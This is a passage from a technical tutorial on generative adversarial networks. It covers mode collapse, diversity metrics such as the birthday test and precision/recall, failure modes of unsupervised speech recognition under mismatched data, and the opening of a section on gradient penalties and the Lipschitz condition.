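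### A ring of eight Gaussians

Metz and colleagues tested this on points in the plane. The target was eight Gaussian clusters, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 2. Each had a standard deviation of 0.02, so neighbouring clusters were about 77 standard deviations apart, with practically no data in between. Under ordinary training, the generator put most of its output on one cluster at a time and kept moving around the circle without settling. With 10 unrolling steps, it soon spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

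Their follow-up experiments support the explanation that the discriminator lags. In the original set-up, dropping the second gradient term made no difference, probably because the small discriminator nearly converged between generator updates. When they gave the generator five updates for every discriminator update, training needed five unrolling steps to converge with the second term and ten without it. Keeping a set of earlier discriminators, which could in principle stop the generator from returning to old outputs, didn't visibly help.

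Limited capacity doesn't explain every failure to cover the data. Arora and colleagues give a smaller example than the ring, in which a generator flexible enough to match the data still cycles. The real data are three equally likely points on a circle, 120 degrees apart. The generator outputs three points and can place them anywhere, so it can match the data exactly. The discriminator's score is a sum of three bumps, which it can also place anywhere. If all three generated points start together and both players always make their best reply, the generated points stay together forever, jumping in each round to the neighbourhood of a different real point. The proof covers full best replies and a simplified objective without logarithms, so it doesn't predict what small gradient steps will do.

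The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't seem to cause mode collapse either. The *Tutorial* notes that networks also collapse when trained on approximations of a different divergence that heavily penalises missing modes. Generators also often collapse to fewer modes than minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence would produce.

### What a small discriminator can't detect

Even perfect optimisation would leave a problem if the discriminator is too small. Arora and colleagues made this precise. Take $m$ random samples from a distribution $\mu$, and let $\hat\mu$ be the distribution that picks one of those samples at random. A discriminator with $p$ parameters can't separate $\mu$ from $\hat\mu$ by more than $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$, if

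$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $c$ is a universal constant, and $\Delta$ bounds the size of the function applied to the scores (for example, a logarithm whose input is kept away from zero). $L$ limits how fast the scores change with the parameters, and $L_\phi$ limits how fast that function changes with the scores. Up to constants and logarithms, about $p/\varepsilon^2$ distinct outputs are enough that the discriminator cannot distinguish them from the whole distribution.

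The proof starts with one fixed discriminator, whose average score on $m$ random samples differs from its true average by more than $\varepsilon/4$ with probability at most $2\exp(-\varepsilon^2 m / 2\Delta^2)$. But the bound must hold for every discriminator at once, and there are infinitely many. So the proof lays a fine grid over the parameter space, with a number of points roughly exponential in $p$. Every discriminator is close to some grid point and gives nearly the same scores as the discriminator at that point. The failure probabilities over the grid add up to a small total as long as $\varepsilon^2 m$ exceeds a multiple of $p$ times a logarithmic factor.

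More training data don't help, because the limit comes from the number of parameters. Checking for memorised training examples doesn't help either, since the $m$ outputs can all be new.

But the theorem proves only that a suitable small set of outputs exists, not that a network can generate it or that training will find it. The set can also be much larger than the word "collapse" suggests. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million. A random sample of that size from the ring would include all eight clusters in almost exactly the right proportions. The theorem is therefore relevant to targets with an enormous variety of outputs, such as photographs of faces, but can't explain why a generator would miss seven clusters out of eight. Smaller sets may also fool the discriminator, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

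Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, reply that the discriminator only has to detect impostors that the generator can produce, and a list of $m$ points is usually not among them. They measure success with the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For generators that are invertible neural networks, they construct discriminators with one extra layer. The largest gap in average score that any of these discriminators can give between two distributions from such generators is at most $W_1$ and at least the square of $W_1$, up to factors that depend on the networks. A small gap therefore means that the distributions are close. If most modes of the real data are far apart compared with $W_1$, the generator must cover most of them. For simpler families,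 the discriminators can be very small. A single ReLU unit (a weighted sum with negative values set to zero) is enough for Gaussians, although the guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows.

This result answers the theoretical dilemma, but under demanding assumptions: the generator class must contain the real distribution, the discriminators must suit that class, and the discriminator must reach its optimum. For photographs, nobody knows how to check the first condition. Bai and colleagues conjecture that the lack of diversity in practice comes from poor optimisation rather than from discriminators that are too weak in principle. They cite anecdotal evidence that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a finished generator's outputs from real data.

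Tang (2020), in *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets*, provides more direct evidence. Tang used artificial data with unlimited samples and, in one set-up, generated the "real" data with a random network of the same design as the generator. A perfect set of parameters therefore existed, but several distance measures showed that training failed to find it. One measure was how accurately a new classifier, trained after the generator was finished, could separate real from generated samples. An accuracy of 75% implies that the two distributions differ by at least 0.5 in total variation, on a scale from 0 to 1. This test is useful for any generator, but it detects every kind of mismatch, not just missing modes.

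### Why a collapsed generator can stay collapsed

Cycling is one way for optimisation to fail. Getting stuck is another, and Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, trace it to the form of the loss. They consider $n$ real points $x_1,\ldots,x_n$ and $n$ generated points $y_1,\ldots,y_n$, with a discriminator that assigns each point a raw score $f$. Most adversarial losses judge real and generated points separately:

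$$\min_{y}\;\sup_f\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl[h_1(f(x_i)) + h_2(-f(y_i))\bigr]$$

The original loss has $h_1(t) = h_2(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$. The relativistic paired loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced, instead compares each generated point with a real one:

$$\min_{y}\;\sup_f\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h\bigl(f(x_i) - f(y_i)\bigr)$$

The pairs are arbitrary, so this loss needs no labels. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the intended mapping from a swapped one.

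Two real points and two generated ones give only a few cases. The original loss values here are half those in the coin table because of the factor $1/2n$.

| Generated points | Original loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One on its paired real point, the other elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 |

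To escape collapse, one of the two generated points has to cross the empty space from the real point they share to the other real point. This move first raises the original loss from −0.477 to −0.347, so collapse is a local minimum of that loss. The paired loss stays at −0.347 during the crossing and drops to −0.693 on arrival.

The general theorem for separate losses assumes that the real points are distinct and that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both have a supremum of 0. Its other conditions concern $\xi(m) = \sup_t\,[h_1(t) + m\,h_2(-t)]$, the contribution of one real point with $m$ generated points on top of it:

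- $\xi(m) < \xi(m-1)$ for $m$ from 1 to $n$, so each extra copy still lowers the loss.
- $\xi(m) > m\,\xi(1)$ for $m$ from 2 to $n$, so piling up $m$ copies lowers the loss less than covering $m$ different points.

For the original loss, $\xi(1) = -1.386$ and $\xi(2) = -1.910$. A second generated point on an occupied real point therefore lowers the sum by 0.52, while on an unoccupied real point it would lower the sum by 1.386. Anywhere in between, it contributes nothing. Under these conditions, every arrangement that places all generated points on real points, with at least one real point used more than once, is a strict local minimum but not the global one. There are $n^n - n!$ such arrangements, which is 2 for two points, 21 for three and almost 10 billion for ten.

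For the paired loss, Sun and colleagues assume distinct real points and a concave $h$ with supremum 0 and $h(0) < 0$. They prove that from any arrangement of generated points, a continuous path leads to a global minimum without the loss rising. The logistic, hinge and least-squares versions meet these conditions, but the Wasserstein loss doesn't, because its $h(t) = t$ has no upper bound.

A path that never rises may still be flat, as in the table, and gradient descent has no direction to follow on a flat stretch. Both theorems also assume that the discriminator can be any continuous function. Sun and colleagues extend the results to network parameters only when the networks are expressive enough and the generator meets a further condition. The theory therefore shows that the paired loss removes one obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

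Their experiments suggest that this obstacle is real. On 100 points in two clusters, at 0 and 4, training with the original loss stalled with all outputs near 0. The discriminator's scores were about 1/3 at 0 and 1 at 4, which are the optimal scores for a coin that always lands heads. Training with the paired loss escaped this stall about three times faster. According to the paper's appendix, with narrower networks the original loss failed to find both clusters in two of five runs, while the paired loss found them in all five.

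Uneven data make mode collapse harder to escape. If one cluster holds two thirds of the points, the collapsed generator's loss falls from −0.477 to −0.561, while the optimum stays at −0.693. In that experiment, the generator collapsed with the original loss but produced the right proportions with the paired loss. When trained on handwritten 5s and several times as many 7s, the generator produced only 7s with the original loss, whereas 13 of 64 samples were 5s with the paired loss. This is a problem for learning without labels, because uneven frequencies also help identify a mapping.

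On natural images, the benefit of the paired loss depends on the set-up. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it improved the Fréchet inception distance of a standard convolutional network from 49.1 to 33.8. With spectral normalisation, which restrains the discriminator, the improvement was smaller, from 28.1 to 27.2. On STL-10 without normalisation, the paired loss gave a slightly worse distance, 52.5 against 50.4. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) combines the paired loss with gradient penalties.

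### Good samples and steady losses

Looking at a sample of a generator's outputs is an unreliable way to detect mode collapse, because collapse can make them look better. A generator that drops rare modes produces more typical examples and can devote its whole capacity to them. A grid of 64 pictures is also too small to show which of 1,000 kinds are missing.

Metz and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10 with 0, 1, 5 and 10 unrolling steps and saw no obvious difference in picture quality. For each training image they tested, they then searched for the noise vector that brought each generator's output closest to it. The generators with 10 unrolling steps gave the closest match for 61% of the images, and those with none for 0.63%. The search revealed a difference they had not seen by eye, but these percentages exaggerate it, since the average squared error fell only from 0.0231 with no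 unrolling to 0.0181 with 10 steps.

Steady losses don't rule out mode collapse either. In the coin table, the objective stays at −0.955 while the generator jumps back and forth between heads and tails. In the two-cluster runs that failed, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 0.48, the value for full collapse. Sun and colleagues could recognise the failure from this value because they knew that success would give 0.69. With real data, nobody knows the value for partial collapse in advance, and a weak discriminator's loss can reach 0.69 while many modes are missing.

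### Counting modes

If the modes are known, one can count how many appear in the generated images. Stacked MNIST is a dataset made for this purpose. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 equally likely combinations. A classifier reads the digits in the generated images, and the score is the number of combinations that appear at least once.

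Metz and colleagues drew 25,600 samples from each generator and counted how many of the 1,000 possible combinations appeared. With a discriminator a quarter of the reference size, ordinary training covered about 31 combinations on average, and 10 unrolling steps raised this to 327. At half size, the averages were 628 without unrolling and 817 with it. Reasonably large networks covered all 1,000 without unrolling, so a full score on this test is weak evidence of diversity on harder data.

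The count also ignores proportions. A generator that produces a single combination 90% of the time and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all 1,000 would still cover about 923 of them in 25,600 samples. Metz and colleagues also reported a divergence between the generated and real frequencies, which would be large for such a generator. Neither measure detects a lack of variety within a mode, such as every 7 having the same handwriting, and a classifier will assign digits even to an unreadable smudge. The count needs no classifier for phoneme strings, and it can help in choosing between trained models.

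### The birthday test

Even when the modes are unknown, repeated outputs can reveal that a generator's range is small. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based a test on the birthday paradox: among only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. They drew $s$ samples, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, checked these by eye for near-duplicates, and repeated the process with new samples.

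If a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one duplicate in $s$ samples is about

$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

The probability of finding a duplicate among $s$ samples from $N$ equally likely outputs reaches 50% at $s \approx 1.18\sqrt{N}$. Arora and Zhang round the resulting estimate to $N \approx s^2$. Finding duplicates in half of all batches of 400 indicates about 160,000 distinct outputs, or 115,000 without the rounding.

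That result was for DCGAN, a standard convolutional network of the time, on just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. ALI, which also trains a network to map images back to noise, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million distinct faces. For Stacked GAN, tested on CIFAR-10 class by class, batches of 50 were enough for cars and frogs, which suggests about 2,500 distinct pictures of each, while the most varied classes needed 500. The nearest training images to the duplicates were clearly different, so the generators weren't just copying. These results are for generators from 2017 and are weak evidence about current ones.

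Arora and Zhang also varied the size of DCGAN's discriminator. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. This fits the capacity theorem, but they call the experiment a crude first test.

The estimate of $N$ assumes that all outputs are equally likely. If one picture makes up 10% of the distribution and the rest is endlessly varied, a batch of 20 contains that picture at least twice 61% of the time, which would suggest only a few hundred distinct outputs. It would still be correct to conclude that something is wrong. Blurry or noisy outputs are a bigger problem, because neither a program nor a person can reliably judge whether two of them are the same.

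The test also compares generated outputs only with each other. A generator that produces a million different men's faces and no women's would do as well as one that produces a million different faces of both men and women. Real examples of short text also repeat, so anyone who uses the test on short text should run it on real data first.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall compare generated outputs with real ones and separate two kinds of error. Precision is the share of generated outputs that look real, and recall is the share of real examples that the generator could have produced. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) estimates both from nearest neighbours. A pretrained network first turns every image into a list of numbers, or feature vector. Around each real vector, one draws a ball that reaches to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour.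 The union of these balls, $R$, approximates the region of real images. The same procedure gives a region $S$ for the generated images. With $n$ real vectors $r_i$ and $m$ generated vectors $g_j$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\#\{j : g_j \in R\}}{m}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\#\{i : r_i \in S\}}{n}$$

High precision with low recall indicates collapse, as *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. On the ring of eight Gaussians, a generator stuck on one cluster would have a precision near 1 and a recall of about 1/8.

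A single stray output can inflate recall enough to hide mode collapse. Suppose the generator covers only the cluster at (2, 0) but also emits one point at (−1, 0). That point's nearest neighbours are in the covered cluster, about 2.9 units away, and a ball of that radius around it contains the seven missing clusters. Recall jumps from 1/8 to nearly 1, while precision hardly changes. *Rarity Score* (2022) also notes that isolated generated samples inflate the estimated region. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme example in which the generated set contains only the two training images furthest from each other, yet scores 1 on both precision and recall. The example works only if each image appears once. In a large sample from such a generator, each image's nearest neighbours would be exact copies of it, so the balls would shrink to zero radius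 and recall would fall to nearly zero.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed coverage as an alternative to recall. Coverage uses balls only around the real examples and measures the fraction that contain a generated output. In the ring example, it would stay at 1/8 despite the stray point.

Coverage also has weaknesses. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six diversity measures on simple artificial data where the right behaviour was clear. The table gives the results of the checks that concern modes for recall, coverage and probabilistic recall (a later variant of recall).

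| What happens to the generated data | Recall | Coverage | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten modes disappear one by one | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Nine of ten modes fade away together | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Modes are missing at first, then extra ones appear | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| One wide blob replaces two separate modes | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All six measures failed the last check. Probabilistic recall moved in the right direction on the other three, but it failed the stricter versions, which require values close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can show whether a generator is good, and that they are at best useful for comparing generators.

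Even comparisons need care, because the size of the real dataset affects every measure tested, in many cases even at around 10,000 examples. A sensible precaution is to split the real data in half and treat one half as generated samples. The resulting recall is roughly what a perfect generator would score with the same number of samples, which makes it a far more useful reference point than 1.

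## Recognising plausible outputs that do not follow the input

A generator could score as well as a perfect one on all of these measures and still transcribe every recording as the wrong sentence, because the measures don't compare outputs with their inputs. Some wrong mappings are consistent relabelings that no discriminator can detect. Others leave traces, many of which a designer can find without labels.

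### Inputs as a source of randomness

In the first toy language, one generator ignored the sounds and flipped a coin. A speech recogniser usually has no separate source of randomness, since the recording is its only input, but it can use random variation in the recording itself, such as the exact level of the background hiss. Suppose the text consists of three sentences with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%. A flexible network could measure the hiss and output the first sentence for the quietest 50% of recordings, the second for the next 30% and the third for the noisiest 20%. Its outputs would be real sentences in exactly the right proportions, so an ideal discriminator would score all of them 0.5. A flexible enough network could do the same with millions of sentences.

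Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) argue in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* that if nothing ties the output to the source image, the source images play the same role as the Gaussian noise in an ordinary GAN. Running the network twice on the same input doesn't expose the problem, because the network gives the same wrong answer both times.

Giving the generator only a small part of the input at a time rules out most of these solutions. In the three-symbol language from before, a generator that receives one sound at a time might pick symbols using the hiss. If the hiss at one position is independent of the hiss at the next, every ordered pair makes up 11.1% of its output. In real text, pairs that move forward in the cycle are much more common than pairs that move backward, and repeats such as AA never occur, so a discriminator that receives pairs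 can easily detect the difference.

A generator that chooses symbols partly at random also fails to match the text's pair frequencies. Let $M$ be the matrix of probabilities that each sound becomes each symbol, and $J$ the matrix of pair frequencies in the text. The output has pair frequencies $M^{\top} J M$. If these equal $J$, then $\det(M)^2 = 1$, because $J$ has a nonzero determinant. A matrix of probabilities whose rows sum to one satisfies this only if it is a pure relabeling. The one-sound generator therefore has three solutions, the correct assignment and the two rotations, while a generator that reads the whole recording has infinitely many.

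Real systems use narrow generators. *Completely Unsupervised Phoneme Recognition by Adversarially Learning Mapping Relationships from Audio Embeddings* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) groups speech segments into clusters and uses a lookup table from cluster to phoneme as the generator. wav2vec-U, the system in *Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), has a generator with about 90,000 parameters and a single convolution that covers four segments. If the segments were independent noise, neighbouring outputs could still be slightly correlated because they share three of their four segments, but outputs four or more positions apart would be independent, so any longer patterns would be missing. Yang and colleagues assume local structure, which is a similar restriction.

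In wav2vec-U, the generator's window of four segments is a weaker restriction than it appears, because the segments can carry information from far outside the window. They summarise features from wav2vec 2.0, a large network pretrained on speech, which computes each feature from the entire recording. The generator's single layer probably limits it as much as its narrow window does.

The lookup table experiments provide some evidence on flexibility. When the text consisted of the transcripts of the same recordings, with the pairing removed, accuracy on the training set rose with the number of clusters and reached 52.5% at 1,000. The ceiling was 59.0%, the accuracy of a table that gives every cluster its most common phoneme. With unrelated news text, accuracy peaked at around 300 clusters, although the ceiling kept rising. One explanation is that each extra cluster needs its own phoneme assignment,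 and unrelated text constrains fewer of these assignments. With 300 clusters, test accuracy was 50.3% for matched text and 34.1% for unrelated text, compared with 4.8% for always guessing the most frequent phoneme. These experiments used phoneme boundaries marked by people, so they provide little evidence about fully automatic systems. The ceiling also shows how a narrow input limits accuracy, since no lookup table can separate two phonemes that share a cluster.

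A network that uses its input only as a source of randomness produces fluent text that doesn't match what was said, which is obvious to anyone who speaks the language. A designer who doesn't speak it can cut recordings into short pieces, shuffle the pieces and transcribe the result. A faithful recogniser produces garbled text, to which a language model assigns a much lower probability than to normal output. If the text stays fluent, the fluency comes from the network rather than the speech. Another test is to replace the second half of a recording with speech from a different one before computing any features. The transcript of the first half should hardly change. Adding faint noise to a recording should also change its transcript very little.

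If a system fails these tests, the first change to try is a generator with fewer layers and a shorter window. A lookup table always passes the shuffling test, even when its entries are wrong, so the test is informative only for generators with a longer window.

### Frequent patterns and short windows

*Towards End-to-end Unsupervised Speech Recognition* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a cruder shortcut, in which the generator could keep producing the most common n-grams (runs of $n$ symbols) whatever the speech contains. Trivial solutions were a known problem before adversarial speech recognition. *Unsupervised Sequence Classification using Sequential Output Statistics* (Liu, Chen and Deng, 2017) proposed a cost function for learning without labels and found it less likely than earlier ones to get stuck in such solutions.

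The discriminator's scores favour common patterns early in training. Suppose one pair of phonemes makes up 4% of real pairs and another makes up 0.1%, while an untrained generator produces each 1% of the time. An optimal discriminator would give the common pair a score of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$ and the rare pair $0.1/(0.1+1) \approx 0.09$. The generator can therefore improve its score by producing the common pair more often, even where the input speech contains the rare one. If the discriminator adapts quickly enough, the common pair's score falls to 0.5 once the generator produces it as often as it occurs in real data. If the discriminator adapts too slowly, the generator produces the pair too often, as in mode collapse.

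Even a discriminator that keeps pace with the generator can't check how patterns fit together over spans longer than its window. Suppose a language has only two sentences, ABC and DBE, which are equally common, and each of its five sounds corresponds to a different symbol. There are 120 ways to match the sounds to the symbols.

| Discriminator's window | Frequencies it can check | Relabelings left |
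|---|---|---|
| 1 symbol | B 33.3%, the others 16.7% each | 24 |
| 2 symbols | AB, DB, BC and BE, 25% each | 4 |
| 3 symbols | ABC and DBE, 50% each | 2 |

With a window of two, a generator can exchange C and E undetected. It then emits ABE and DBC, which never occur in the language, but every pair in them is common and has the right frequency. A window of three detects this exchange. It still misses one wrong relabeling, which exchanges the two whole sentences, because they are equally common.

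The discriminator in wav2vec-U stacks three convolutions of width 6, so each of its scores depends on $3 \times 5 + 1 = 16$ segments. In its successor, wav2vec-U 2.0, Liu and colleagues average the local scores to get one score for the whole sequence. A transcript made of natural phrases in an absurd order can therefore get a good score.

A longer window isn't always necessary, because short patterns can carry enough information to learn from, at least when symbol positions supply some of the rest. *Unsupervised Speech Recognition with N-Skipgram and Positional Unigram Matching* (2023) describes a system without a discriminator that matches only how often each symbol occurs at each position and how often groups of up to $N = 3$ symbols occur near each other, with gaps allowed. The system was competitive on TIMIT, a small English benchmark, and more consistent across settings than the adversarial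 approach.

A generator with this problem produces transcripts that share stock phrases and make no sense as sentences. One way to test whether the discriminator's window is too narrow is to measure, for several values of $n$, what share of the output's n-grams occur in a large body of real text, and compare that with the share for real sentences held out from the text. If the output scores lower only when $n$ exceeds the window, a wider window is the first thing to try. If the same phrases appear for unrelated recordings even at short lengths, a wider window probably won't be enough, and the generator needs a loss that ties its output to the audio.

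### When the class shares differ

So far the two datasets have come from the same population. Suppose instead that half of the inputs belong to class A and half to class B, while the target data are 70% A and 30% B. If the generator matches the target distribution exactly, 70% of its outputs are A. Only 50% can come from A inputs, so at least 20% of all inputs are B inputs that come out as A. That is two in every five B inputs. For any number of classes, with input shares $p_k$ and target shares $q_k$, the smallest possible share of errors is

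$$\tfrac12 \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The objective penalises the faithful generator. Its outputs are half A and half B, while the target data are 70% A and 30% B, so the optimal discriminator scores A at $0.7/1.2 \approx 0.583$ and B at $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. The objective, which the generator minimises, is then about −1.344, compared with −1.386 for a generator that turns 40% of the B inputs into A. Because the difference is small, early stopping or a network's bias towards small changes may preserve the faithful mapping, but this is less reliable with longer training.

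Cohen and colleagues trained models to turn one type of brain magnetic resonance image (Flair) into another (T1), using synthetic scans. For CycleGAN, they kept the share of source images with tumours at half and raised the share in the target set from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. They then translated 300 new images with each trained model. As the tumour share in the target set grew, a separate classifier labelled more of the translated images as tumours. CycleGAN removed tumours when trained on healthy targets and added them when trained on tumour targets. Cycle consistency didn't prevent either, partly because a generator can hide the information needed to reconstruct the source image inside the translated one.

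The classifier was only 80% accurate, so its label for a single image is unreliable, but classifier error can't easily explain the trend across 11 models. The labels can also miss smaller changes. In some examples, the classifier gave the correct label for every model's output even though the tumour had visibly shrunk or grown. The researchers call their demonstration a caricature, and few hospitals would accidentally collect a target set with no tumours. A cancer-imaging review, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), suggests that one cause of these tumour changes is a discriminator that has learned to rely on features more common in one set, such as tumours. Where annotations exist, it proposes an extra reconstruction loss for the annotated areas.

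A related theorem concerns domain-adversarial learning, where a classifier has labels for one domain, such as printed digits, and must also work on another, such as photographed house numbers. A network turns both into features, and a discriminator tries to tell which domain each feature came from. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove for two classes that

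$$\varepsilon_L + \varepsilon_U \;\ge\; \tfrac12\bigl(d(Y_L, Y_U) - d(Z_L, Z_U)\bigr)^2$$

whenever the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $\varepsilon_L$ and $\varepsilon_U$ are the error rates on the labelled and unlabelled domains, $Y$ stands for the distribution of true labels and $Z$ for the distribution of features. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits. The proof goes from the true labels of one domain to its predicted labels, then to the predicted labels of the other domain, then to that domain's true labels. The first and last steps are at most the square roots of the error rates. The middle step is at most $d(Z_L, Z_U)$, because applying the same classifier to both sets of features can't move them further apart.

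The bound is loose, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the tightest. If the features are perfectly aligned and the classes are split 50/50 in one domain and 70/30 in the other, the bound guarantees a total error of at least 1.5%, while simple counting guarantees at least 20%. Because the features are aligned, the classifier must predict class A with the same frequency $r$ in both domains. Its errors are therefore at least $|r - 0.5|$ and $|r - 0.7|$, which add up to at least 0.2.

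Equal class shares don't guarantee success either. In another example from the same paper, the labelled points lie evenly between −1 and 0 and the upper half is class 1, while the unlabelled points lie evenly between 1 and 2 and the lower half is class 1. Assigning class 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both sets correctly. Shifting the first set up by 1 and the second down by 1 makes both fill the interval from 0 to 1, so no discriminator can separate them, but their classes are reversed. Any classifier is then wrong in exactly one domain at every point, so the two error rates add up to 1.

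In experiments on three digit datasets, accuracy on the unlabelled domain rose within the first 10 iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the labelled domain kept improving. This fits the theorem, but the alignment of wrong classes, as in the shifted intervals, could also have contributed. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), concludes that better alignment means worse joint error when label proportions differ between the domains. Strictly, better alignment raises the lower bound on the joint error, and the actual error can still fall for a while, as it did in those first iterations.

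In 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how mismatched text affects speech recognition. They trained a recogniser on audiobook speech and replaced part of the audiobook text with text from elsewhere. With no replacement, the character error rate was 33.0%.

| Replacement text | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | – | 39.4% | 48.3% |
| Wikipedia | – | 42.8% | 57.1% |
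| Image captions | 37.0% | 75.6% | – |

The recogniser in this test matches symbol statistics directly and has no discriminator, so distribution matching itself causes the damage, not adversarial training. Captions also differ from books in much more than the frequency of individual syllables. Merely using different sentences does less harm. The full system's error rose from 23.4% to 26.8% on spoken captions when the text came from other captions in the same collection, but from 21.8% to 35.9% on audiobooks, where the unmatched text came from a separate corpus.

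When the composition of a group of inputs is known, the visible symptom is a class that appears too often or too rarely in their outputs. Translated scans of healthy volunteers, for example, should show no tumours. Another test, which does not require knowing what the inputs contain, is to resample the target data so that a suspect class is half as common, then retrain. If many of the same inputs now get a different class, the outputs depend on the target set's composition. Random variation between runs can also change outputs, so the comparison needs several seeds for each version of the target data.

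The composition of the target data is the first thing to change. Labelling a few hundred inputs by class often takes much less work than producing pairs, and it gives an estimate of the share of inputs in each class. The designer can then resample the target data to match. For speech, this mostly means finding text of the same kind as the recordings.

### Inputs with no counterpart in the target data

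Sometimes the target data lacks a class that the input contains. Recordings contain pauses, for example, but ordinary text has no symbol for them. Baevski and colleagues removed silence from their audio with an automatic detector, which missed some of it. Their generator could output only phonemes, so it had to turn every remaining pause into a phoneme, and they noticed that it reused a particular one for silence. This interfered with the language model that later turned the phonemes into words, and the results were much worse.

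They therefore added a silence symbol to the generator's possible outputs and inserted it into the text, at both ends of every sentence and at random between words. The table gives the phoneme error rate on a harder part of LibriSpeech, averaged over 20 seeds, with the standard deviation.

| Set-up | Phoneme error rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.4 ± 1.2% |
| No silence symbols at the ends of sentences | 25.8 ± 0.7% |
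| No removal of silence from the audio | 29.3 ± 2.0% |

Both changes worsen the results by far more than the variation between seeds. The silence symbols at the start and end of sentences probably matter because recordings often begin and end with a pause. If the real text never has silence symbols there, the discriminator can tell from the first symbol that a correct transcript was generated. The generator keeps the silence symbol under both changes, so the table doesn't measure the damage from the reused phoneme itself.

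The number of silence symbols also matters, for the same reason as class shares. If words average four phonemes, inserting silence at a quarter of the word boundaries makes it about 6% of the symbols, and inserting it at every boundary makes it 20%. If pauses make up 6% of the audio segments, a generator that matched the 20% share would get at least 14% of its outputs wrong. An insertion rate of 0.25 worked best in Baevski and colleagues' experiments, but wav2vec-U 2.0 used 0.5, so the rate is worth tuning for each system.

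Rare syllables present a similar problem. Wang and colleagues kept only the 2,048 most frequent English syllables and replaced all others with one catch-all symbol, which made up 7% of the audiobook text. When the model output this symbol at recognition time, they used its second choice instead, which reduced the character error rate by about 1% compared with deleting the symbol.

Classes missing from the training data also cause errors in models trained without a discriminator. Cohen and colleagues trained one model on paired images with a plain pixel-by-pixel loss. It was the most stable of their models, but when its training data contained no tumours, it couldn't properly translate images with tumours.

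In a transcript, the symptom is a phoneme that keeps appearing between words or at the ends of sentences where it makes no sense. Feeding the generator a few seconds of recorded silence can identify this phoneme, as can computing the average loudness of the segments behind each output symbol. A phoneme whose segments are unusually quiet is probably the misused one. Comparing each symbol's frequency in the output with its frequency in the text also helps, because a symbol that the generator never uses may be one whose sound it is transcribing with another symbol. The first remedy is to remove as much of the unmatched material from the inputs as possible, then give whatever remains its own symbol in both the generator's outputs and the target text.

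## Limiting the discriminator with gradient penalties

A gradient penalty changes the discriminator, whereas the remedies in the previous section change the data or the generator. The penalty is a term in the training loss that limits how steeply the discriminator's score changes with its input. Its main purpose is to keep the generator's training signal usable.

### A discriminator that is too good

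*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with two parallel lines. The real data lie evenly along a vertical segment at horizontal position 0. The generator's outputs lie evenly along an identical segment at position $\theta$, its only parameter. The segments don't overlap unless $\theta = 0$, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ whether $\theta$ is 5 or 0.001. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, the distance each point has to move, so it shrinks as the generator approaches the data.

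The discriminator's gradient has the same problem. Suppose the generator is at $\theta = 1$ and the discriminator scores a point at horizontal position $x$ by $D(x) = 1/(1+e^{k(x-1/2)})$, where a larger $k$ separates the segments more sharply. The table gives the size of the generator's gradient under the original loss, $\log(1-D)$, and under the practical alternative, $-\log D$.

| Sharpness $k$ | Score of generated points | Gradient, original loss | Gradient, alternative loss |
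|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.067 | 9.93 |
| 40 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000008 | 40 |

With the original loss, a better discriminator gives the generator almost no gradient. The alternative loss avoids this here, but its gradient grows with $k$, so the size of the generator's steps depends on how sharp the discriminator is. If the discriminator's score is completely flat around the generated points, the gradient is zero under both losses. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the point where the generator's training stops completely.

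### The Lipschitz condition

A function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le K\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

For a differentiable function, this means that the gradient is never longer than $K$. The condition matters because of a duality theorem that expresses the Wasserstein distance as a contest between critics:

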